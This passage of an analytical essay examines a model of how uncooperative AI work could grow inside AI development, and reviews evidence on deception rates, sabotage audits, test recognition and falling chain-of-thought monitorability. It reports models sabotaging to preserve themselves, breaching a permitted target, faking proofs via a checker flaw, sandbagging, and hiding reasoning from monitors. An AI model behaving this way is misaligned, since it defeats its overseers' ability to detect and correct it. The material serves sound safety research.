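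A more serious simplification is that developers never correct cooperative work by mistake. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks are uncooperative. With O_fix at 0.28, developers correct 14 of them. If their monitors also wrongly flagged just 2 percent of the other 950 tasks, developers would "correct" 19 cooperative ones, more than the 14 uncooperative ones. They might waste effort, or train useful habits out of the next model. The equations leave out this harm, so they understate the drawbacks of stricter suppression. In a reply to a reader of *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, Johnston confirms a related assumption, that detectors do not become less precise over time. He suggests comparing the judgements of older and newer detectors case by case, to track correct and mistaken flags separately.

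The model also assumes that people must observe a fault before they can do anything about it. But some methods of AI control limit what a possibly uncooperative AI system can do, so that developers can use its work without knowing whether it would misbehave. A company that relied on such methods might be safer than the equations imply.

### Two asymmetries

Johnston treats the pools alike except in two respects. Accidents turn cooperative work into uncooperative work and never the reverse, and suppression acts only on uncooperative work.

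He attributes the one-way leakage to neglect. Evading oversight often helps a model finish a task or score well, so it can pick up the habit without anyone teaching it. Cooperation takes attention to maintain and will probably decline if developers or AI systems stop maintaining it. Careless work by an uncooperative system is unlikely to make its successor lastingly more cooperative. Work moves back into the cooperative pool only when somebody deliberately corrects it.

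This is reasonable for bad habits and less so for deliberate sabotage. If a model tries to hide a preference in its successor's training data and fails, the successor would presumably be an ordinary cooperative model. The equations can represent such a failure only as a k_uu below 1, which removes the work from total production instead of moving it to the cooperative pool. The difference hardly matters when the uncooperative share is 5 percent.

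As for suppression, people and cooperative systems share the task of finding misbehaviour, whereas uncooperative systems may have nothing in common except that an audit would flag them. A model that hands in unfinished work gains nothing by protecting one that hides its reasoning. Johnston accepts that uncooperative systems could begin to act together, particularly if their share of the work grew large, but he leaves this out.

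Suppression limits the growth of uncooperative work, but leakage keeps it from disappearing. Even if q_u were zero today, F_u would still be (1 − O_fix) × L_k, which is positive unless people fix everything. So the best outcome the equations normally allow is a low, steady level of misbehaviour.

### Turnover

New production changes the workforce gradually, because older systems stay in use for a while:

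q_u′ = γ × (F_u / F − q_u)

F_u / F is the fraction of new production that is uncooperative, and the share always moves towards it. If that fraction is 8 percent and the present share is 5 percent, the share rises.

The turnover rate γ governs how quickly this happens. If AI labour only grew and no system ever retired, γ would be 1. With retirement, developers also have to replace what they lose. Let o be the average life of a system, measured in the model's units of growth. A fraction 1/o of the workforce then needs replacing per unit, and

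γ = 1 + 1/o

Johnston sets γ to 1.75, assuming that a major model release arrives about every six months and replaces about half of what determines how the models behave. With a higher γ, the share reaches the same long-run value sooner. He ties turnover to the growth of AI labour, but turnover could lag behind that growth if training runs or human approvals took a fixed number of months while AI labour grew faster and faster.

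### Detection against evasion

O_fix has so far been just a number. It comes from a second contest, between the people and systems that find misbehaviour and whatever makes it hard to find. Johnston keeps track of three stocks, each per unit of AI labour:

- b, coverage of misbehaviour that people have documented but not fixed
- s, coverage of misbehaviour that they have fixed
- e, evasion, meaning all the ways for misbehaviour to escape existing methods, whether or not anyone designed them

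The visual explainer from EleutherAI draws e as fog. In the equations, coverage and fog determine two fractions:

O_obs = (b + s) / (b + s + e)

O_fix = s / (b + s + e)

O_obs is observability, the part of current misbehaviour that people detect, and O_fix is the smaller part that they have also fixed. These formulas are a modelling choice, since many others would also rise with coverage and fall with evasion, and Johnston offers no data that favour these.

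The stocks change as follows:

b′ = F_m / F − ρ × b − b

s′ = ρ × b − s

e′ = F_e / F − e

New findings enter b, and developers move them into s at the fix rate ρ. The last term subtracted in each line is dilution. A fixed set of tests covers a smaller share of the work as AI labour grows, so developers have to keep adding coverage to stop that share from shrinking.

If the flow through b and s has settled down, s equals ρ × b, and

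O_fix = O_obs × ρ / (1 + ρ)

With Johnston's central ρ of 1.27, developers have fixed 56 percent of the misbehaviour they can see. If they see half of all misbehaviour, O_fix is 0.28. Even an unlimited fix rate could only raise it to 0.5, because developers can't fix misbehaviour they haven't seen.

Johnston keeps ρ constant, although it could rise if one fix came to cover a whole family of faults, or fall if fixes generalised less well as systems change. A constant rate also means a fault documented yesterday is as likely to be fixed tomorrow as one documented a year ago. Real backlogs probably contain some easy faults that get fixed quickly and some hard ones that stay.

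New coverage comes from cooperative AI systems and people:

F_m = c_m × (q_c + q_h / a_AH)

The constant c_m is the productivity of monitoring relative to the growth of AI labour, and a_AH compares AI systems with people at building monitors. Johnston sets a_AH to 1, which means that AI labour that matches people at building AI also matches them at building monitors.

New evasion has two sources:

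F_e = c_0 × F + a_EM × c_m × q_u

The term with c_0 applies even when no system behaves badly. An autonomous research organisation, even an honest one, is much harder to check than an assistant that does a few well-defined tasks. Johnston calls this passive opacity and assumes that each unit of new automation adds the same amount of it. Opacity could grow faster if the work became more complex, or more slowly if new monitoring methods transferred easily to unfamiliar work.

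The remaining term, a_EM, represents active evasion by uncooperative systems. It is the ratio of evasion to monitoring, taking into account how easy each is and how much effort each side puts in. If evasion and monitoring are equally easy, but uncooperative systems devote half of their capacity to evasion while cooperative ones devote a tenth of theirs to monitoring, a_EM is 5. Johnston uses 2. He reasons that an uncooperative agent will try harder because it may lose everything if caught once, while a cooperative agent can tolerate missing a case. He admits he has no strong reason to prefer 2 to 10.

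Since c_m appears in both formulas, raising it alone would strengthen both monitoring and active evasion. To represent a company that spends more on monitoring, one has to raise c_m and lower a_EM so that their product stays the same. Otherwise, the calculated benefit of extra monitoring will be too low.

### One step by hand

The following values describe Johnston's starting point:

| Quantity | Value |
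|---|---|
| Uncooperative share q_u | 0.05 |
| Cooperative share q_c | 0.95 |
| Human ratio q_h | 5 |
| Leakage rates k_cu and k_hu | 0.062 |
| Self-propagation rate k_uu | 1 |
| Fixed fraction O_fix | 0.28 |
| Destruction fraction δ | 0.7 |
| Turnover rate γ | 1.75 |

Cooperative systems and people together leak 0.062 × (0.95 + 5), or 0.369. Existing uncooperative work adds 0.05, so G_u is 0.419. Developers correct 28 percent of this, or 0.117, by destroying 0.082 and redirecting 0.035. The remaining 0.302 gets through as F_u.

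Without any destruction, total production would be 0.95 + 5 + 0.05 = 6. Subtracting the 0.082 leaves F at 5.918. The uncooperative part of new production is then 0.302 / 5.918, or 5.10 percent, and

q_u′ = 1.75 × (0.0510 − 0.05) ≈ 0.0017

After a tenth of a time unit, about three weeks at Johnston's central growth rate, the uncooperative share has risen from 5.00 to 5.02 percent and the human ratio has fallen from 5 to about 4.5.

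Observability barely changes either. Suppose total coverage (b + s) and evasion e both start at 1, so that O_obs is one half. Johnston chooses c_m so that new coverage exactly offsets dilution. Per unit, passive opacity adds about 1.007 to evasion, active evasion adds 0.017 and dilution removes 1, so evasion rises by a net 0.024. O_obs therefore falls by about 0.6 percentage points per unit.

This calm start tells us nothing about the future, because Johnston chose the leakage rate to keep today's share roughly steady. A more revealing exercise is to repeat the calculation at parity, changing only q_h from 5 to 1:

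| | q_h = 5 | q_h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected leakage, as part of new production | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| Uncorrected inherited work, as part of new production | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Total uncooperative part | 5.1% | 6.3% |
| Change in q_u per unit | +0.2 points | +2.2 points |

Leakage hardly changes because, under the model's assumptions, people and cooperative AI systems leak at the same rate. Inheritance triples because people start each generation without inherited machine habits, and as they do less of the work, the habits of existing AI systems have more influence on the next ones. The uncooperative share grows about thirteen times as fast, even though no system became worse between the two columns.

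Estimates of where development now stands also matter. Johnston's q_h of 5 represents a 20 percent speedup from AI. METR's central estimates for Anthropic imply that removing AI would reduce progress by about 40 percent, which corresponds to a q_h of 1.5. If those estimates are right, Anthropic is already much closer to the right-hand column than to the left.

### When uncooperative work is no longer rare

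Johnston built the equations for a world in which cooperative work greatly outweighs uncooperative work, and he trusts them less once q_u passes 10 percent. In the formula for F_u, developers correct the same fraction of misbehaviour whether there is a little or a lot, but real auditors would run out of time as the amount grew. A large uncooperative pool might also attack or capture cooperative work rather than just hide from it.

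The model also leaves out how people would react. A company that saw misbehaviour in a fifth of its AI-development work would presumably move money and staff from expansion to repair, or stop. The model keeps people's safety effort constant relative to the rest of development, so its results are forecasts of what happens if nobody changes course. At high shares of misbehaviour, some of these omissions make the model too optimistic and others make it too pessimistic. Johnston doesn't consider the difference between a high but stable share and complete takeover meaningful.

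### Weak and strong propagators

Treating all uncooperative models as a single pool is crude, even when the pool is small. It gives the same k_uu to a model that has picked up a careless habit and to one that deliberately passes on a hidden aim.

Suppose half of the uncooperative work has a self-propagation rate of 0.5 and the other half a rate of 1.5. The average is 1, as in Johnston's central case. Ignoring leakage and corrections, the faster-spreading kind makes up 75 percent of the pool after one generation of copying, and the average rate is 1.25. After two generations it makes up 90 percent, and the average is 1.4. A constant k_uu leaves out this increase in the average, which happens even though neither kind's own rate changes.

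In an appendix to the EleutherAI post, Johnston proposes splitting each pool into several classes, for example five, ordered by how strongly their behaviour persists. Each class would have its own rate of reproduction, and work could leak from one class to another. He gives the example of an attacker who spends $1,000 to poison a dataset and gains control of 0.01 percent of a later model's responses. The attacker is a strong propagator of bad behaviour, but the poisoned responses are weak propagators because they don't poison anything themselves. If most propagation works like this, strong propagators will take over more slowly than in the arithmetic above. However, some traits may be both easy to pass on and good at spreading further, so Johnston doesn't claim that more classes would make the forecast better or worse.

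He compares the proposal with a refinement in epidemiology. Textbook epidemic models give every infected person the same chance of recovering each day, however long they have been ill. Models that split the infection into successive stages produce more realistic durations and usually fit outbreak data much better. The comparison suits the repair of faults better than it suits propagation, because a fault passes through stages (unnoticed, documented, fixed), whereas weak and strong propagators exist side by side.

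Rates could also vary over time. Someone might discover a new way for misbehaviour to spread, and it might work well until developers closed it off. Johnston expects such swings to raise the risk overall, because a bad period can do permanent damage while a good one brings little lasting safety.

All these refinements need numbers that are hard to find. Five classes on each side would require 10 reproduction rates and as many as 90 rates of leakage between classes, but the available data barely constrain the single k_uu in the current model.

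## How often do today's systems misbehave in development work, and how much is detected?

Most of the inputs to the two-pool model depend on how often AI systems are caught misbehaving. Johnston puts this observed rate at 2.5 percent of AI work. He averaged two kinds of measurement, one from ordinary ChatGPT conversations and one from simulated coding and research jobs. Neither measures how often AI systems misbehave in real work building other AI systems.

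### Deception in everyday use

OpenAI's reasoning models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. A monitor reads this text and flags answers that misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions, for example by reporting a tool run that never happened or including an invented citation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, the safety report that accompanied the release, the monitor flagged about 4.8 percent of answers from o3, released in April 2025, and about 2.1 percent of answers from a near-final version of GPT-5's reasoning model.

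On a set of test conversations, OpenAI estimated that 81 percent of the monitor's flags were correct and that it caught 84 percent of the deception. If it did equally well on real traffic, false alarms and missed cases would nearly cancel out, and o3's true deception rate would be 4.8 × 0.81 / 0.84, or 4.6 percent. But if deception was rarer in real traffic than in the test set, a larger share of the flags were false alarms.

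Johnston describes the rate as falling from 4.8 percent for o3 to 1.6 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Both figures are right, but OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also gives a much higher one for the model in between:

| Reasoning model | Answers flagged as deceptive |
|---|---|
| o3 | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.6% |

Four numbers that go down, up and down again are poor evidence of a trend. OpenAI has also broadened what it counts as deception. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking* card adds tests for whether the model asks users for unnecessary confirmations or uses a calculator tool to avoid citing sources, both of which GPT-5.1 had done.

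OpenAI also gave its models coding tasks that were impossible to complete, and the deception rate rose from 17.6 percent for GPT-5.1 to 25.6 percent for GPT-5.2. The average over all conversations hides this result, which matters more for AI development. OpenAI considers some of this deception arguably benign. For instance, when the task didn't match the codebase, GPT-5.2 tended to write the whole codebase from scratch, which is at least an attempt to do the job. But AI development consists largely of code, much of it hard, and Johnston mentions METR's finding that models cheat more on difficult problems. This suggests that chat traffic understates the rate in development work. Johnston made no adjustment for this because his other source probably errs in the opposite direction.

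### Sabotage in simulated jobs

That other source is a set of automated audits at Google DeepMind. *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) tested Gemini models in 17 simulated settings, each with some incentive to sabotage. Sabotage would help the model preserve itself or gain power in some settings, and finish a legitimate task in a way the user had not intended in others. A second AI system simulated the environment. The Gemini models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 percent of the runs.

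*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, the DeepMind team's own summary of this work, adds that the rate rose to as much as 8 percent when the second system tried to provoke misbehaviour. It attributes most of the sabotage to overeagerness. Gemini either noticed that a scenario was fictional and played the villain, or pursued its assigned goal so hard that it ignored unstated limits. In one scenario, the model had to summarise a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing it. Deleting a sentence about wiping the model's weights cut the sabotage rate from 6.2 to 0.2 percent. More generally, the rate fell close to zero as the researchers made the settings more realistic and removed nudges to misbehave.

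It is therefore unclear whether Johnston should have used 2.5 percent or something near zero. Few real coding jobs include a threat to delete the model, but many have deadlines and scores that reward cutting corners. One of the DeepMind researchers argues in the discussion that a model whose conduct depends on trigger phrases effectively has an alignment problem, because people won't avoid every such phrase. Johnston thinks his figure for the uncooperative share is more likely too high than too low.

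The DeepMind team also ran more realistic tests in the company's real alignment research codebases. The researchers planted no weaknesses in the code, because the tasks already gave the model an opportunity to scheme. In one task, Gemini reviewed an upgrade to the system that monitors models like itself for scheming. A model that wanted to escape supervision could have found an excuse to undo the upgrade. Without special prompting, no Gemini model schemed in any of these tests. The researchers then tried ten prompts that encouraged the model to think about its situation or act more purposefully, without giving it a hidden goal. Two of these prompts led to scheming, and only in Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

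The UK government's AI Security Institute has run similar tests on Claude models. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes 297 scenarios in which a model works alone as a research agent inside an AI company. Some of the research would threaten the model's own continued operation. Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 never began to sabotage the work, and the two newest almost never refused to help with it, although earlier models often had. This is encouraging, but even if the scenarios were 297 independent trials, finding no sabotage would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 percent.

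The institute also gave each model the records of a job that another model had already begun to sabotage, to test whether it would correct the damage or carry on. Mythos Preview carried on in 7 percent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent, Opus 4.6 in 3 percent and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued a job whose records included reasoning about sabotage, its outputs hid what it was doing in 65 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 percent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The setup is artificial, but agents in a laboratory take over unfinished work from one another. Under Johnston's model, a continued job counts as uncooperative work surviving, even if the second model would never have started it.

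Misbehaviour may also be very unevenly spread. tbreak describes a September 2026 paper by Davide Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who set 100 Gemini agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs, and the trick spread through the agents' shared library. Within 27 minutes, every problem still open had a fake solution. Other agents audited the fakes, warned their peers and filed complaints without human prompting. A sample taken an hour earlier would presumably have shown the agents behaving well, so an average like 2.5 percent is not much use for predicting such a burst.

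### How much do monitors miss?

To estimate total misbehaviour from observed misbehaviour, Johnston needs a figure for observability, the fraction of misbehaviour that existing monitors and audits detect. He uses 50 percent, with a range of 30 to 90 percent.

The range comes from experiments in which researchers have agents carry out hidden side tasks and count how many a monitor catches. The share caught depends mostly on what the monitor can see, such as the agent's reasoning, and on whether it can ask follow-up questions. Johnston also looked at computer security, where organisations have discovered only about 43 percent of break-ins themselves for the past decade, although the typical delay before anyone notices has fallen from about 205 days to 11. Neither kind of evidence comes from an AI company's own development work, and 50 percent is a cautious number somewhere in the middle.

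OpenAI's monitor seems to do much better, at 84 percent, but that figure is for deception that people had already recognised and labelled. Observability also has to include kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to look for, which no labelled test set can contain.

Experiments with planted faults have the same limitation, though they are still the most direct evidence. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic, then tested whether the company's usual pre-release audit would identify them. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and did not wrongly accuse either of two harmless models. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal themselves, so the result shows only that the audit can catch a model that hardly hides. Ward et al. (2025), in *CTRL-ALT-DECEIT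 Sabotage Evaluations for Automated AI R&D*, found that monitors were good at spotting sabotaged code but had more difficulty detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. This gap is worrying for safety research, where poor results often have innocent causes.

*AuditBench* (2026) allows auditing tools to be compared on more cases, using 56 models with planted hidden behaviours. An AI investigator tries to uncover these behaviours with different tools, some of which only change the prompts while others inspect the model's internal workings. The benchmark can show which tools find more, but the share they find measures observability in real development work only if the planted behaviours resemble those that arise naturally.

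### Models that recognise a test

All of these tests become less informative if a model recognises them as tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of its real tasks, but recognises 80 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1 percent and may conclude that the model is five times safer than it is.

*Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that in 48 percent of samples, GPT-5 reasoned about how its work would be graded. UK AISI found that all four Claude models could reliably tell its scenarios from records of real use when asked. DeepMind reports little awareness of being tested in its tests on real codebases, but it counted only the cases where Gemini raised the matter unprompted. In the discussion section of *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, its researchers accept that they would probably have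 found more with AISI's method. They consider AISI's result an upper limit, because a model told that one of two records is a test can recognize it much more easily than a model that encounters the test while working. They also point out that they used Google's own code, while AISI had to adapt outside code to resemble Anthropic's.

Recognising a test usually made Gemini behave better, but sometimes it inferred that the test measured skill at deception and tried to deceive. Developers therefore can't assume that the true rate of misbehaviour is higher than the rate they measure.

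### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Until recently, a model's chain of thought gave developers a partial way around this problem, because a model that planned to cheat would often write down the plan. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) notes that reading this reasoning can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and answers. Models were also bad at changing how they reasoned on request, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presents this weakness as reassuring.

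GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, is a setback for detecting misbehaviour. *Astra is hard to monitor* reproduces a passage from the model's system card that defines monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. OpenAI measured this with and without giving the model an incentive to evade the monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as reporting a "substantial decrease" from previous models. Astra also has much more control over its own reasoning text. Forkast reports that it scored 60.9 percent for such control, compared with 16.1 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

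OpenAI concludes in *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, though this finding comes mostly from tests in which researchers told the model to do so. The company has found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

The cause of the decline is disputed. Astra uses recurrent depth, a design that runs calculations through the same network layers several times, so the model can do more of its thinking without writing it out as text. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, relays OpenAI's claim that this design had little or nothing to do with the decline, but doubts it. The safety experts whom Fortune (2026) interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further,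 until people can no longer read any of a model's reasoning.

Astra also appears to behave better than Sol. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation, which METR later investigated. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its permitted target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, and testers can observe the behaviour without reading the model's reasoning. However, Transformer reports that Astra mentions being tested much more often than Sol does, and that Apollo Research therefore considered its own tests of Astra less useful.

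When scores improve while monitoring weakens, it is hard to tell whether behaviour has improved. If developers observe misbehaviour in 2.5 percent of tasks and detect only half of all cases, the true rate is 5 percent. If the observed rate then falls to 1.5 percent while the share detected falls to 30 percent, the true rate is still 5 percent. A company that publishes only the observed rate would report a 40 percent improvement, whether or not misbehaviour had become less common. Nobody knows whether anything like this happened with Astra, since the chain of thought is only one of the things that monitors use.

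### From 2.5 percent to 5

Johnston estimates the uncooperative share by dividing the observed rate by observability:

0.025 / 0.50 = 0.05

The result depends heavily on both inputs:

| Observed rate | Observability 30% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 2.5% | 8.3% | 5.0% | 2.8% |
| 5% | 16.7% | 10.0% | 5.6% |

The top row uses the sabotage rate from the spreadsheet scenario after the researchers removed the threat. At the other extreme, Johnston considers an observed rate of 20 percent, taken from audits that deliberately provoke misbehaviour. With 30 percent observability, that rate implies misbehaviour in 67 percent of the work. The data are therefore consistent with almost any rate of misbehaviour, from a negligible share of the work to a majority of it.

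Dividing by observability also assumes that two very different methods miss the same fraction of misbehavior. OpenAI's monitor checks real conversations with no advance information about what each one might contain. In the Gram audits, the researchers designed the temptation and could examine the whole run afterwards, so they were much less likely to miss half of the sabotage. But they couldn't know how often such temptations arise in real work, and the division doesn't correct for that.

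### The fix rate

Johnston estimates the fix rate from Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in 2025. An AI auditor puts a model through many invented situations, and an AI judge scores the model's conduct. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a first trial with 14 models and 111 starting instructions, which brought out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic's system cards now give scores for misaligned behaviour from 1 to 10, where 1 is best.

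The scores on a given card come from the same version of the audit, so Johnston could follow how they fell from older models to newer ones. He subtracted 1, the lowest possible score, from each score and found that the remainder halved about every four months across five cards. If a score fell from 1.8 to 1.4 in four months, for example, its half-life would be four months with the subtraction and about 11 months without it.

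He then converted this to the model's clock, using an estimate that AI labour doubles every five months:

ρ = doubling time / half-life = 5 / 4 = 1.25

His figure of 1.27 is the doubling time of five months divided by a half-life slightly under four months. This ratio correctly gives the decay rate per unit of growth, where a unit is growth by a factor of e. A half-life of four months means a decay rate of 0.693 / 4 per month, and a unit of growth takes 5 / 0.693 months, so the 0.693 cancels out when the two are multiplied.

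The five-month doubling time is a compromise between two growth rates. The revenue of leading AI companies grew about 3.2-fold per year, which implies a doubling every 7.2 months. Computing power and better algorithms together gave 10- to 15-fold growth per year, which implies a doubling every 3 to 3.6 months. If Johnston had used three months, the fix rate would be 0.75, and if he had used seven, it would be 1.75. His published range of 1.1 to 2.0 is too narrow because it reflects only the differences between the Anthropic cards.

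A Petri score combines frequency and severity in a judge's opinion, so a fall from 1.8 to 1.4 need not mean that the model misbehaves half as often. Developers may also have trained newer models on situations like those in the audit, and newer models may be better at recognising the audit. Either would lower the scores without an equal fall in misbehaviour at work. Johnston assigns any concealment by models that recognise the audit to observability rather than to the fix rate, which simplifies the equations but means that an error in one causes an error in the other. When Anthropic re-scored older models with newer versions of the audit, their scores tended to rise, so the earlier versions had missed something.

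### Working out leakage

No one has measured leakage, the misbehaviour that people and cooperative AI systems produce by accident. Johnston infers it by asking how much leakage would be needed to explain today's uncooperative share. If that share is steady at 5 percent, 5 percent of new production must also be uncooperative:

(1 − O_fix) × G_u = 0.05 × F

As before, O_fix is 0.28 and G_u is all the uncooperative work before corrections. Total production F is 6 minus whatever the corrections destroy, which is 0.7 × 0.28 × G_u. So

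0.72 × G_u = 0.05 × (6 − 0.196 × G_u)

and G_u is 0.411. Existing uncooperative work accounts for 0.05 of this. The other 0.361 must have leaked from 5.95 units of human and cooperative AI labour, which gives a leakage rate of 0.361 / 5.95, or about 0.061. Johnston's published value is 0.062, a negligible difference.

His published range, 0.062 to 0.083, is harder to explain. It depends on whether misbehaviour is steady or falling by up to 22 percent per unit of growth. The formula gives 0.061 for a steady share and about 0.052 for a falling one, because less leakage would be needed if the share were falling. Both values are below the published range. Using a turnover rate of 1 instead of 1.75 and a fixed fraction of 0.46 instead of 0.28 would give 0.063 to 0.082, so the published range may be left over from an earlier version of the calibration.

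The assumed trend deserves more attention than the third decimal place. Johnston takes the 22 percent fall from OpenAI's deception figures and says their raw endpoints would imply 32 percent. But a drop from 4.8 to 1.6 percent between April and December 2025 is much steeper. At a five-month doubling time, those eight months are about 1.1 units of growth, so the rate of decline would be about 100 percent per unit (the model uses continuous rates, so 69 percent per unit means halving). The same formula would then put leakage at only about 0.02. If we include GPT-5.1's 7.7 percent, though, the decline largely disappears, and a flat trend is at least as defensible.

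The leakage rate also depends on how much work people still do. METR's estimates for Anthropic imply a q_h of 1.5. At that value, existing uncooperative work would account for more of today's misbehaviour, and the leakage rate would fall to about 0.049.

The calculation cannot show whether AI systems leak more than people do, because Johnston assumed that both leak at the same rate. Most of the labour in the calculation is human, so we could learn little from even perfect data on the present about the rate that matters once AI systems do most of the work.

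### Measurements and guesses

AI systems gathered most of the evidence for the calibration, and Johnston made the final judgements. Leaving aside self-propagation, the inputs have very different amounts of support:

| Input | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Observed misbehaviour | 2.5% | Measurements of chat traffic and simulated jobs |
| Observability today | 50% | Judgement, from monitoring experiments and computer security |
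| Long-run observability | 50% | Assumption that it has already settled |
| Uncooperative share | 5% | Calculated from observed misbehaviour and observability |
| Doubling time of AI labour | 5 months | Growth in revenue, computing power and algorithms |
| Fix rate | 1.27 | Falling Petri scores and the doubling time |
| Human labour relative to AI labour | 5 | Staff estimates, with a guessed discount for exaggeration |
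| Human leakage | 0.062 | Calculated from the other inputs |
| Cooperative AI leakage | 0.062 | Assumed equal to human leakage |
| Turnover rate | 1.75 | Rough appraisal of how often major models appear |
| Destruction fraction | 0.7 | Rule of thumb about how developers suppress misbehaviour |
| Evasion relative to monitoring | 2 | Judgement |
| AI relative to people at monitoring | 1 | Assumed equality |
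| Passive opacity relative to monitoring | About 1 | Calculated from long-run observability |

Only the observed rate and the Petri scores come directly from tests of AI systems. The assumption about long-run observability has especially weak support. Johnston reasons that AI development has gone on long enough for detection and opacity to reach a balance, but says he has no direct evidence of this. Astra's lower monitorability is evidence against it, at least for one company and one detection method.

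### Misbehaviour that spreads

Hardly any of this evidence supports Johnston's assumption that all of the misbehaviour reproduces itself. When ChatGPT invents a citation for someone writing an essay, the mistake usually goes no further than the essay. It could influence a later model if the conversation became training data, but OpenAI's monitor doesn't track what happens to an answer later. The Gram audits are more relevant, since an agent that weakens a safeguard in a real codebase could affect later systems, but they also count only the misbehaviour and don't measure its consequences.

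If one tenth of today's misbehaviour spreads, the uncooperative share, properly defined, would be 0.5 percent, and the same balance calculation would give a leakage rate of about 0.006 instead of 0.061. EleutherAI reports that the uncooperative share would then eventually settle around 1.5 percent, far below the 25 percent of the central calibration. Whether the result is comfortable or alarming therefore depends on how much misbehaviour is assumed to spread, which matters much more than whether the observed rate is 2 or 3 percent.

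Because Johnston expects more misbehaviour to spread in future, he includes some of that expected spread in today's number. His central calibration therefore mixes present rates of misbehaviour with a guess about future propagation, and a reader could easily mistake it for a description of current conditions. Starting with a small self-propagating share and letting it grow over time would represent his expectation more naturally.

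Companies could narrow this down with records they already keep. For each incident a monitor flags, they could note whether the affected work went into training data, a grader, an evaluation or the code that trains a later model. Incidents that touched none of these have little chance of spreading. The rest would give an upper limit on the share that matters for the model, based on development work rather than chat traffic and simulations.

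## Where does the model lead, and where is the boundary of control?

If companies carry on as they do now and Johnston's central values are right, the uncooperative share of the work rises from 5 percent to about 25 percent and stays there. That is two and a half times the level he counts as high-risk.

The share rises slowly. AI labour starts at a fifth of human labour and, according to EleutherAI, overtakes it after 2.3 doublings, or about a year. The share shows no unusual change at that point. It crosses 10 percent roughly 1.4 years after parity, when AI labour is about ten times human labour, and passes 20 percent only after more than five years, when AI labour is thousands of times human labour. These dates rest on the strong assumption that AI labour keeps doubling every five months.

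Inheritance causes most of the rise. If uncooperative work never led to more of it, leakage alone would keep the share near 5 percent. Once the share has reached 25 percent, leakage contributes only about 4 percentage points to the uncooperative share of new production, and inheritance contributes the other 21.

### Finding the fixed points by hand

The following calculation isn't Johnston's, but it uses only his equations and central values. Suppose AI labour has grown so large that human labour no longer matters (q_h = 0), and that coverage and evasion have had time to settle. Observability then depends only on the make-up of the AI workforce:

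O_obs = q_c / (q_c + 1.01 × F + 2 × q_u)

q_c is the coverage that cooperative AI systems produce, 1.01 × F represents passive opacity, and 2 × q_u represents active evasion. As before, O_fix is 56 percent of O_obs.

Take a share of 10 percent. A little trial and error gives total production F as 0.974, so O_obs is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.98 + 0.2), or 0.43, and O_fix is 0.241. Then:

G_u = 0.062 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.156

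F_u = (1 − 0.241) × 0.156 = 0.118

F = 1 − 0.7 × 0.241 × 0.156 = 0.974

F_u / F − q_u = 0.121 − 0.1 = +0.021

New production is 12.1 percent uncooperative and the existing workforce only 10 percent, so the share rises. The same steps at other shares give:

| Uncooperative share | Observability | Uncooperative part of new production | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 4.5% | +4.5 |
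| 10% | 43% | 12.1% | +2.1 |
| 25% | 34% | 25.0% | 0.0 |
| 50% | 20% | 49.2% | −0.8 |
| 93% | 2% | 93.0% | 0.0 |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.0 |

The share rises when it is below 25 percent and falls when it is between 25 and 93 percent, so 25 percent is stable. Above 93 percent it rises toward 100 percent, which is also stable, so 93 percent is the boundary between the two basins.

When the share is below 25 percent, leakage adds more uncooperative work than developers correct. Above 25 percent, developers have more inherited misbehaviour to correct, and their corrections slightly exceed leakage. But evasion also grows with the share, and by 93 percent monitors detect only about one case in 40, so corrections no longer make up for leakage.

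Johnston distrusts his equations above 10 percent, so the 93 percent figure doesn't establish a generous margin of safety. The real boundary would be much lower if uncooperative systems attacked the remaining cooperative ones, though there might be no boundary if people switched the uncooperative systems off.

The share also changes very slowly at such high levels. Going from 95 to 96 percent would take more than 60 units of growth, during which AI labour would multiply by more than 10 to the 26th power. No company could therefore ever observe the boundary, even though it exists in the mathematics.

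### A 4 percent change in self-propagation

The picture changes a great deal if uncooperative work reproduces itself slightly better or worse than cooperative work. With everything else at its central value, the same arithmetic gives:

| Self-propagation rate k_uu | Share settles at | Basin boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 24% | None: every start below 100% leads to 24% |
| 1.00 | 25% | 93% |
| 1.03 | 35% | 61% |
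| 1.04 | 100% | None: every start leads to takeover |

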